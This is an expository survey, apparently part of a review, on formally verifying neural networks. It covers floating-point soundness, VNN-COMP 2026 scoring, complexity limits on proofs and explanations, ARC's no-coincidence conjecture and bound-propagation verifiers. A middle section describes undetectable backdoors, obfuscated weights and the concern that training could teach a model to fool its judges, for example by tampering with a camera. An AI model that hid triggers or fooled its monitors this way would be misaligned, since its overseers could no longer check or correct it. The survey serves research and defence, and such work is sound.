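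The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. For an alphabet of two symbols and θ = 10, the table has about 4 million entries, which are easy to compute. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸, and each entry needs a run of the model. Filling in the table means running the model on every string of up to 2θ tokens. The guarantee for individual strings therefore covers only inputs the procedure has already tried, and for those the recorded outputs are more accurate than the automaton. Agarwal and colleagues mention sampling as a way to reduce the computation.

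The paper also proposes a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a known automaton. The test needs only samples of the model's text, but the number of samples required again grows exponentially with θ. The paper reports no experiments on real transformers and gives the exponential growth as the reason. It therefore offers a possible method for getting from transformers to automata, but no evidence that the method works on a trained model.

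### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and activations as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Subtracting before adding 1 gives 1, and so does 64-bit arithmetic in either order. A network's output can therefore depend on the number format and on the order in which the hardware adds the terms of a sum.

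Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They took 32 images from each of two standard datasets and adjusted their brightness until a verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then ran the network in five ordinary implementations on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found a change that the proof covered but that still altered the answer. This is not the failure rate for ordinary images, because they chose images at the very edge of what the verifier would certify. A second verifier, which computes looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits and none of the adjusted ones. Because of those looser bounds, Jia and Rinard could invalidate its proofs only when they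 also chose the network's weights.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) separates normally trained networks from manipulated ones more clearly. The certificates it examines use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε, no input change of size ε can alter the predicted class. Murray searched for errors in the certificates that a formally verified program, which assumes real arithmetic, produced for three normally trained image classifiers. The search found no errors for ordinary test images at the usual values of ε, between 0.14 and 0.3. It found counterexamples only for specially constructed images and values of ε of about two millionths or less.

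Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger while the real-number function stayed almost the same. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 7.9% of the certificates for a classifier of colour photographs. A user may reasonably ignore rounding at these values of ε only if they trust the source of the weights.

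Murray's remedy requires the winning class to lead by an additional margin, which allows for rounding across all inputs within ε. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted and took only milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. It handles only simple networks without attention. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

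Other verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations but still aim to bound the outputs the network would give in exact real arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such bounds can miss outputs of the deployed network, because hardware, software libraries and the number of inputs processed together can change the order of additions, and so the rounded result. They built networks that work normally in some environments and misclassify nearly everything in others. Every verifier they tested missed at least one of these hidden behaviours. Szász and colleagues offer no sound verifier, but suggest that bounds can be reliable if the deployment always uses the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows them exactly.

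Networks that use only integers avoid part of the problem, since integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a number becomes too large to store. The usual real-number verifiers do not work unchanged on these networks, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe separate methods for them. They also note that most verifiers analyse a copy of the network in a standard file format, ONNX, which does not record the order of operations. The ONNX documentation defines convolution, a basic step in image classifiers, in one informal sentence.

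### How VNN-COMP 2026 checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a contest between verifiers. When two tools give conflicting results for a claim, the organisers of VNN-COMP look for a counterexample from the tool that reports a violation. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated conditions. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because one tool could correctly prove the original claim while another found a "counterexample" just outside the permitted inputs, and both answers would count as correct.

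The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, on a CPU. If the output also meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points, compared with the 10 points earned for a correct answer. If the output misses those conditions by no more than 10⁻⁴, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate category, which still earns the tool full points but does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

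For example, suppose an output of 5 or more is unsafe, and a tool submits a permitted input for which ONNX Runtime computes 4.99995. The true value could lie on either side of 5, so neither tool loses points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime rounds its results too. The rules make the verdict reproducible, but a borderline case could get a different verdict on another computer.

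The organisers also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the specification language. Cordeiro and colleagues had criticised the old version because it had no formally defined syntax or meaning and could not express properties that compare several networks. The new version has a formal grammar and can refer to more than one network.

### Sampling, scaffolding and tools

A deployed network is usually one part of a larger program. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about such a program into three steps. The first proves a property of the network itself. The second shows that the property keeps its intended meaning when other code converts real-world data into numbers for the network and converts its outputs back. The third derives the behaviour of the whole program.

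Converting inputs to numbers can itself cause problems. If a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier may allow every number in between, because treating the values separately takes more computation. It can then report a failure at 0.97, an input that never occurs. For images, the conversion includes the camera. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6% difference in accuracy after accounting for camera noise and image processing.

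In a language model, software called a sampler randomly picks each token using the network's probabilities. In exact arithmetic these probabilities are never zero, so unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, any text has some chance of appearing, and a proof about the model's output would have to bound that chance. Changing the sampler's settings changes the chance of a given text even if the network's weights stay the same. A sampler that always picks the most probable token removes the randomness, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can determine which one is picked and change the rest of the answer.

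Scaffolding is the software that assembles prompts, stores notes and calls the model repeatedly. Tools let the model search the web, run code or change files. When a tool returns a web page, the page becomes part of the next input, so the possible inputs include whatever strangers put online. The model's output also becomes part of the next input, so a proof about this loop would need an invariant, which is a condition on the accumulated text that every call preserves. A programmer can write such a condition in one line for a counter or a sorted list, but nobody knows how to write one that captures "nothing in this text will lead the model to do harm".

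The scaffolding is ordinary code, with discrete states and modules that can have contracts. Engineers can prove that it never deletes a file outside a certain folder, whatever the network outputs. Koomullil's proof checker for agents' actions uses this approach to provide guarantees without requiring knowledge of the weights.

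## What computational complexity rules out, and what it leaves possible

Even with an exact specification and exact arithmetic, proving something about a network can take more computation than is practical. Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Some of its results limit every method of verifying networks, including those not yet invented.

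### NP, coNP and #P

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. Theorists use this as a rough definition of a practical algorithm. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential, needs about 10³⁰.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "a or b or not c", the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. If so, that assignment is the proof. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such an assignment.

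A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Such a translation is called a reduction. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP, which most researchers believe is impossible.

For questions in coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in coNP, because one assignment that makes it true proves that the answer is no. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some formulas are false under every assignment but have no short proof of this.

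#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that ask how many solutions an NP question has. The count reveals whether there are any solutions at all, so counting is at least as hard as deciding.

### From 3-SAT to a ReLU network

A reduction from 3-SAT shows why verifying networks is hard. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause (a or b or not c) becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

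If at least one term is true, the ReLU receives zero or less and the result is 1. If all three are false, the ReLU receives 1 and the result is 0. For m clauses, the final unit adds the clause results and computes ReLU(sum − (m − 1)), which is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

The assignment a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 makes the clauses (a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c) both true, so the output is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. With a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, only the second clause is true, so the output is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

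So far this works only for inputs of exactly 0 or 1, and a network accepts everything in between. If every variable is 1/2, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, each clause counts as true, and the output is 1 even for a contradictory formula. The repair is an extra output for each variable:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

The extra output for each input x rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so on this interval it is zero only at the two ends. Under the specification, an output is bad if the main output is 1 and all the extra outputs are 0. Some input with values between 0 and 1 produces a bad output if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses gives a network with only 531 ReLUs.

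*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) contains the first published version of this argument, along with a verifier for ReLU networks. That version's test for values near 0 or 1 was faulty, because every input between 0 and 1 passes it. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows this and replaces the test with the negative of the function above.

Sälzer and Lange also repair the other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had offered the bad input itself as the short proof, but had not shown that some bad input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, the network is a single affine formula, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether any input fits the list and gives a bad output. If one does,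 then some such input can also be written with few enough digits.

Deciding whether some input in a set leads to a bad output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and biases all come from three values, such as −1, 0 and 1. Limiting the number of ReLUs makes the problem easier, because a verifier can try every combination of ReLUs being on or off, solving one linear program for each. Twenty ReLUs need about a million linear programs, but 300 would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

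### Safe networks without short proofs

Deciding whether a network has a bad input is NP-complete, so deciding whether it has none is coNP-complete. A false claim of safety always has a short refutation, which lists the units that are on and off for a counterexample, but a true claim may have no short proof.

Unless NP = coNP, any format for safety proofs that has a sound, polynomial-time checker leaves some safe networks without a short (polynomial-length) proof. If every safe network had one, the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a network is safe would belong to NP, and NP would equal coNP. This limit concerns the length of proofs rather than the difficulty of finding them, so it also applies to proofs built from a reverse-engineered explanation, however good, and to a prover with unlimited computing power.

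The result does not show which networks these are. It describes how proof length grows over an infinite family of networks. Any single safe network has a proof, even if it is only the full list of 2ᵏ linear programs for its k ReLUs.

### Averages

Suppose the network built from a formula receives each possible assignment of 0s and 1s with equal probability. Its average output is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Multiplying that fraction by the total number of assignments gives the exact number that satisfy the formula, so computing the exact average of a network's output is #P-hard.

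An average is often easy to approximate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate the mean of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, for a network of any size. This error is additive, so the estimate may be off by 0.01 whether the true value is 0.5 or 0.000001.

An additive error of 0.01 is too coarse to be useful for rare events. People usually want a relative error, such as an estimate within a factor of two, which is much harder to get. Such an estimate must be exactly zero when the true probability is zero and positive otherwise, so computing one would settle whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. A formula with 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment has an average output of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. No feasible sample can distinguish that from zero, and an efficient algorithm that always could, even a randomized one,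 would solve every problem in NP.

Estimating such a count to within a small relative error is still easier than computing it exactly. Larry Stockmeyer proved in the 1980s that a machine able to solve NP problems quickly could also produce these estimates. In practice, a good satisfiability solver can serve as the core of an approximate counter.

Most theorists expect that a deterministic algorithm can always match the additive accuracy of sampling in polynomial time, but this remains unproven. ARC's matching sampling principle is a related claim about typical random networks, so the #P-hardness of computing exact averages does not contradict it.

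### The difficulty of explanations

Complexity theory also lets us compare how hard different models are to explain. One common form of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values force the model's answer regardless of the other features. If a loan model rejects every applicant who has low income and an unpaid debt, those two features are a sufficient reason for rejection.

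In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Pérez and colleagues asked the same questions about several classes of model with yes-or-no features.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP |
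| Can changing at most k features change the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

A set of features is a sufficient reason for a model's answer if fixing those features guarantees the answer, whatever values the other features take. This is easy to check for linear classifiers and decision trees. For a linear classifier, one can set each free feature to the value that counts most against the current answer and see whether the answer changes. For a tree, one can follow every branch consistent with the fixed features and see whether they all lead to the same answer. For a neural network, even the empty set of features is hard to check, because it is a sufficient reason only if the network gives the same answer on all inputs, and deciding that is as hard as proving a safety property.

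Some questions are harder to answer for a linear classifier than for a decision tree, such as how many settings of the free features leave the output unchanged. A decision tree needs only a sum over its leaves, while for a linear classifier the problem is #P-complete, because it amounts to counting the ways to pack a knapsack under a weight limit.

These definitions let the free features take any values, including combinations that never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that only have to hold on inputs that a separate out-of-distribution detector accepts as in-distribution. It finds that the complexity depends on the detector as well as the model. If the detector is a neural network, it can encode a 3-SAT formula by accepting only satisfying assignments. Checking whether an accepted input could get a different answer then requires solving the formula,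 even if the model only copies one feature. Restricting a claim to realistic inputs can therefore make it harder to prove, although it removes irrelevant counterexamples.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses circuits in a similar way. Its results concern multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers like those in the examples above. Checking that a given circuit reproduces the network's answer on one input is easy, because it only requires ablating everything else and running the network. Finding the smallest such circuit is NP-hard. If the circuit must reproduce the answer on every input, even checking a given circuit is coNP-hard, because this includes checking whether the network's output is constant.

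Many circuit-finding problems stay hard even when the circuit sought is small. They are also hard to approximate, whether the approximation allows an additive error, a multiplicative error or a small probability of a wrong answer. Researchers therefore cannot count on a fast method that always finds a circuit close in size to the smallest one.

Weaker requirements make some of the problems tractable. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail. A binary search over the components, in any order, can find such a circuit. The behaviour is absent with no components and present with all of them, so repeated halving locates a point where adding one more component restores it. This takes about ten runs for 1,000 components, but the circuit may include hundreds that do nothing.

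### Backdoors and obfuscation

NP-hardness shows only that some networks are difficult to analyse. Cryptography can produce difficult ones on purpose.

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on inputs carrying a secret trigger and behave normally otherwise. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that nobody who can only query the model can find it with a feasible amount of computation. The proof relies on the security of digital signatures, which much of the internet depends on.

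A second result is that, for certain learning algorithms based on random features, the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The trainer needs to control only the random numbers used in training, and can otherwise follow a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". But nobody has shown that this second result holds for the way companies train large language models.

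The second result also limits verification. A sound verifier never proves that a model with a backdoor has no trigger. If a fast, sound verifier, given only the weights, could often prove this for clean models from such an algorithm, its verdicts would distinguish clean models from altered ones, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore fail to prove that almost any clean model from these algorithms has no trigger.

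Indistinguishability obfuscation, a more general tool, rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which one a rewritten version came from. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe it exists, and that adversarially obfuscated weights would make ordinary mechanistic analysis hopeless in the worst case. The post describes it as hiding everything except the program's inputs and outputs. That property is stronger than the formal definition requires, and cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can achieve it for all programs. Obfuscation that meets only the formal definition is still a serious obstacle, since it can hide which of two equivalent mechanisms a network uses.

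### Defences that do not rely on the finished weights alone

A defender may know more than the final weights. ARC plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, so that the structure doesn't have to be recovered from the final weights, just as someone who sees a program before it is obfuscated doesn't need to undo the obfuscation.

The backdoor results show that a log of the training data and code may not be enough to rule out a backdoor. If a trainer can plant one through the random numbers alone, the defender must also control or verify the source of randomness. The defender also needs a way to turn observations into a usable description of the network. *A Mike's-Eye View*, which does not claim to speak for all of ARC, says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

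The post uses AlphaZero, a game-playing network trained without human examples, to show that a complete description of a network may not be a useful one. In principle, the rules of the games, the training program and the random seed completely describe the network. But recovering anything from that description by brute force means repeating the training, which only produces the same weights again. A useful record would have to be longer than the seed and much quicker to use.

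An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less control than one who chooses the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted by adding training examples lack cryptographic protection.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats defence as a game. An attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that its answer changes on that input but on almost no others. The defender sees a function and an input, and must judge whether the input is a trigger.

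The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. If the original function belongs to a class that can be learned from examples, the defender can train a fresh copy on the received function's outputs for random inputs. The altered inputs are so rare that the examples will probably include none of them. The copy will then probably give the original output at the trigger, and the defender can detect the backdoor because the received function's output differs.

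Christiano and colleagues find that defence is exactly as hard as learning when computation is unlimited. When computation is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, such as the class of all polynomial-size programs. Small decision trees are an example of the easier case. On uniformly random inputs, a change that affects very few inputs must be on a long branch, so the defender can use the tree's structure to flag any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf, without having to learn the tree.

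*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer g is a linear function in arithmetic that wraps around, so that g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r), and the model f agrees with g on nearly all inputs. The defender draws r at random and computes f(x + r) − f(r) instead of f(x). Each query is a random input, which almost certainly contains no trigger, so the result is almost certainly correct even if x is the trigger. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the weights but does need this knowledge about the task, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the correct answers for a chatbot.

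### Hard cases and typical cases

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often hard cases occur. Deciding whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, yet programs called SAT solvers routinely do it for formulas with millions of variables that come from checking chip designs. The solvers succeed by exploiting structure in those formulas.

The same programs can fail on small formulas. One formula with 380 variables encodes the claim that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes with no two sharing. A person can see immediately, by counting, that the claim is false. Standard solvers produce proofs in a format called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Proofs in a format that allows counting are short. Interpretability could similarly help verifiers by supplying an idea that the standard format cannot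 express briefly.

Katz and colleagues drew the comparison with SAT solvers when they introduced their verifier. They tested it on the 45 prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. The verifier could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, so it did not have to check most of the possible on-off combinations, and it proved several properties. Branch-and-bound verifiers, which split only the cases that stay undecided, also depend on most ReLUs being easy to settle.

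These successes are weak evidence about large models. The collision-avoidance networks are tiny, and few of a language model's components may be easy to discard. Complexity theory does not establish which case is more typical of trained networks. The theorems are about verifying arbitrary networks, but developers can choose to train one that is easier to analyse.

The cryptographic results cover typical cases, but only for networks that somebody deliberately disguised. Whether they apply to ordinary training depends on whether training could disguise a network in a similar way. ARC takes this possibility seriously, because training optimises the weights for the approval of the people who judge the model and may optimise them to fool those people. No result has established or ruled out that ordinary training produces anything like cryptographic obfuscation.

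The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also considered a milder failure, in which a model produces similar outputs by two different mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a safe room either because the room is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think such pairs exist in theory, but adds that one pathological example would leave practical questions open, including how to design algorithms that degrade gracefully when they fail.

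### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there ought to be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Neyman (2025), in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, turned this idea into a precise conjecture for ARC. The conjecture is an attempt to specify when a surprising fact about a computation must have a short explanation.

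The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are electronic circuits in the ordinary sense and not the circuits of interpretability. Each gate in a reversible circuit sends different inputs to different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verification algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

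- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these has about one chance in a million of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should. The probability that none does, which is property P, is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. For n = 20, Neyman's recipe for random circuits, with n² layers of n gates, can produce at most about 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ different circuits, so none of them should have property P by chance alone.

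But a circuit that flips every bit does have the property, because it turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. According to the conjecture, every other circuit with the property also has it for a reason, and a short string can identify that reason.

Neyman rejected a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1, because a verifier could test it on a few random inputs without advice. Such a test would be unlikely to find a violation of P, since only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs violates it in a typical circuit.

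#### The role of the 99%

Deciding whether P(C) is true is coNP-hard. Given an ordinary circuit D with n input bits, build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. It copies x and y, leaves z alone if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input ending in zeros then gives an output ending in zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so P holds if and only if D never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable" where this construction gives "unsatisfiable", but the conclusion stands.)

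If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also believes to be false. But V only has to reject at least 99% of random circuits. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC explains that V can accept any circuit with visible structure that might cause P, such as unusual proportions of the different gates, because at least 99% of random circuits have no such structure.

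V will therefore sometimes accept a circuit for which P is false. If a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the same kind of estimate gives P a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this type for which P is true, and it may be unable to distinguish them from the 63% for which P is false. Acceptance means that C has a feature that makes P plausible, but it is not a worst-case guarantee that P is true.

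The conjecture is also only that the advice exists, not that it can be found efficiently. Someone who obfuscates a circuit could supply the original circuit, its explanation and the random choices used in the obfuscation, and a checker could repeat the process. Someone who sees only the obfuscated circuit might have no efficient way to find any of this. So the conjecture can be true even if obfuscation is possible, and ARC would still need to watch training to obtain the advice.

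#### Evidence and later work

ARC randomly sampled small reversible circuits with property P and reports that each had obvious structure that explained the property. Large circuits remain untested. An earlier version of the principle, about graphs with far more triangles than expected, turned out to be true, but ARC considered the setting too simple to be informative. According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the circuit conjecture is false. One critic argues that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. ARC replies that the conjecture covers only facts too unlikely to occur by chance in even one of the circuits.

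*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, studies whether the 99% could be higher. Deciding whether V accepts a circuit by mistake is a problem in NP. Since deciding whether a circuit lacks property P is NP-complete, a fast translation can turn every circuit that V accepts by mistake into one without P, and every other circuit into one with P. The improved verifier requires advice for both the original circuit and its translation. Circuits with P still pass, and some of the mistakes now fail. Repeating this step lowers the error rate as far as desired, not counting circuits that truly have P, though verification may require much more computation.

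The argument needs the extra assumption that the translation does not send all the mistakes to circuits that V also accepts by mistake. The post's author finds this reasonable, while a commenter from the original discussion sees no clear reason for it. The author also leans towards thinking the conjecture false, but shows why it would be hard to refute. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, and nobody expects such a proof soon. Proving the conjecture may be no easier, since Neyman suspects it cannot be derived from the standard axioms of mathematics. Progress is more likely to come from a specific candidate for V that survives attempts to break it, or from a refutation that relies on an unproven assumption from cryptography.

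Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, begin to extend the conjecture to neural networks. They replace the random circuit with a network with random weights, and property P with the property that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. This property is a surprising coincidence only if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so they ask when that independence holds.

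The answer depends on the activation function σ, which was ReLU in the earlier examples. If σ is nonlinear and its average output is zero when its input is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the correlation between the network's outputs for two different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth. If that average is not zero, some correlation always remains.

ReLU's average output is positive, so in a very wide network two uncorrelated signals have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32, after one layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU's output makes the average zero. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73, so ten layers reduce it to less than a twentieth of its original size. For most activation functions, the result holds only if width grows exponentially with depth, and the derivation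 drops some terms that are small in wide networks.

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They write that if it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should then expect them inside AI models. This conclusion is stronger than the conjecture's falsity would support, because a sparse but infinite family of circuits that have property P and no short advice would be enough to refute it, even if nobody ever met one by accident. Nor would a proof of the conjecture show that trained networks can be explained, because their weights are far from random, and their most surprising property is a low loss on real text, for which no one has yet stated an equivalent of P.

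## Bounding a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs

Deciding whether any input in a region makes a ReLU network produce an unacceptable output is NP-complete, but verifiers can often do so without examining every combination of active and inactive units. They calculate limits that the outputs cannot exceed anywhere in the region. If every output within those limits is acceptable, the network behaves acceptably on the whole region. If the limits are too wide to show this, the verifier has to tighten them or stop without an answer.

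### Interval and linear bounds

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the main methods:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = a − b

The claim is that y is at most 0.6 for every x between 0 and 1. This is true because y equals x up to x = 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, computes a range for each quantity in turn. Since x lies between 0 and 1, so does a. The quantity x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so b lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper limit on y combines the largest a with the smallest b, and the lower limit combines the smallest a with the largest b, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. These limits are correct but do not prove the claim.

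The slack arises because interval arithmetic treats a and b as if they could vary independently. No single input gives both a = 1 and b = 0, since a reaches 1 only at x = 1 and b is 0 only for x up to 0.5. In a deep network the slack tends to grow from layer to layer. The method's advantage is that it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

Linear bounds preserve the connection by writing each unit's limits as formulas in x. Unit a is simply x, because x is never negative. For b, the ReLU's input is z = x − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines over that range. The upper line joins the ReLU's end points and is z/2 + 1/4, which equals x/2. The lower line can be s × z for any slope s between 0 and 1.

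Because the network subtracts b, an upper limit on y requires a lower limit on b:

y ≤ x − s(x − 0.5) = (1 − s)x + 0.5s

Over the whole region, the right-hand side is at most 1 − 0.5s. This limit is 0.5 when s = 1, which proves the claim, but 1 when s = 0, which is no better than before. The upper line for b gives y ≥ x/2, so y is never negative. With the best slope, s = 1, the two bounds give the exact range of y, from 0 to 0.5.

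CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, applies this idea to whole networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each unit by its upper or lower line according to the sign of the unit's coefficient. When only the inputs remain, it takes the worst case over the region. A common rule for the lower line picks whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 leaves less area between the two lines. In the example the areas are equal, so whether the proof succeeds depends on how the tie is broken.

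An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the method used in training, to tighten the limit. In the example, the limit 1 − 0.5s falls as s rises, so the optimiser moves s towards 1, and the proof succeeds once s reaches 0.8. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so stopping the optimiser early only makes the limit looser.

Other verifiers use zonotopes, shapes that in their standard form require the upper and lower lines to be parallel. In the example, both lines then have slope 1/2, and the upper limit is 0.75, which is still too high.

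### Branch and bound

When the limits are still too wide, a verifier can split the region and bound each part separately. When x is between 0 and 0.5, z is never positive, so b is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 0.5. When x is between 0.5 and 1, z is never negative, so b equals x − 0.5 and y is exactly 0.5. The claim holds on both halves, and the verifier doesn't have to choose a slope because the ReLU is a straight line on each half.

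Interval arithmetic still fails on the upper half because it bounds a between 0.5 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, which allows y = 1. Proving the claim this way would require splitting that half into five pieces of width 0.1.

Branch and bound automates the splitting:

1. Search for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradient towards a bad output.
2. Compute limits for the region, and stop if they prove the claim.
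3. Otherwise split the region and treat each part in the same way.

Splitting the input region works well when the network has few inputs. Cutting the range of each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, but doing the same for an image with 150,528 pixel values would give far too many to check. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split on a ReLU, with one case where it is on and one where it is off. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, includes these on/off assumptions in the linear bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN with optimised slopes and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

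Given enough time, a complete verifier proves any true claim and finds a counterexample to any false one. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, because at worst it tries every on-off combination of the ReLUs. An incomplete verifier, such as CROWN without splitting, may return "unknown" however long it runs. Both kinds can be sound. In practice, complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they reach a time limit.

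### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in the 2026 contest. Each verifier had to install automatically and read networks and specifications in the standard formats. The organisers ran all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost, with settings each verifier's developers supplied.

The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Each instance consisted of a network, a claim and a time limit. The organisers added up each tool's points and penalties on each benchmark, then rescaled the scores so that the best tool received 100, so the maximum total was 2,400. The table uses figures from Ladner and colleagues and shares calculated from them.

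| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
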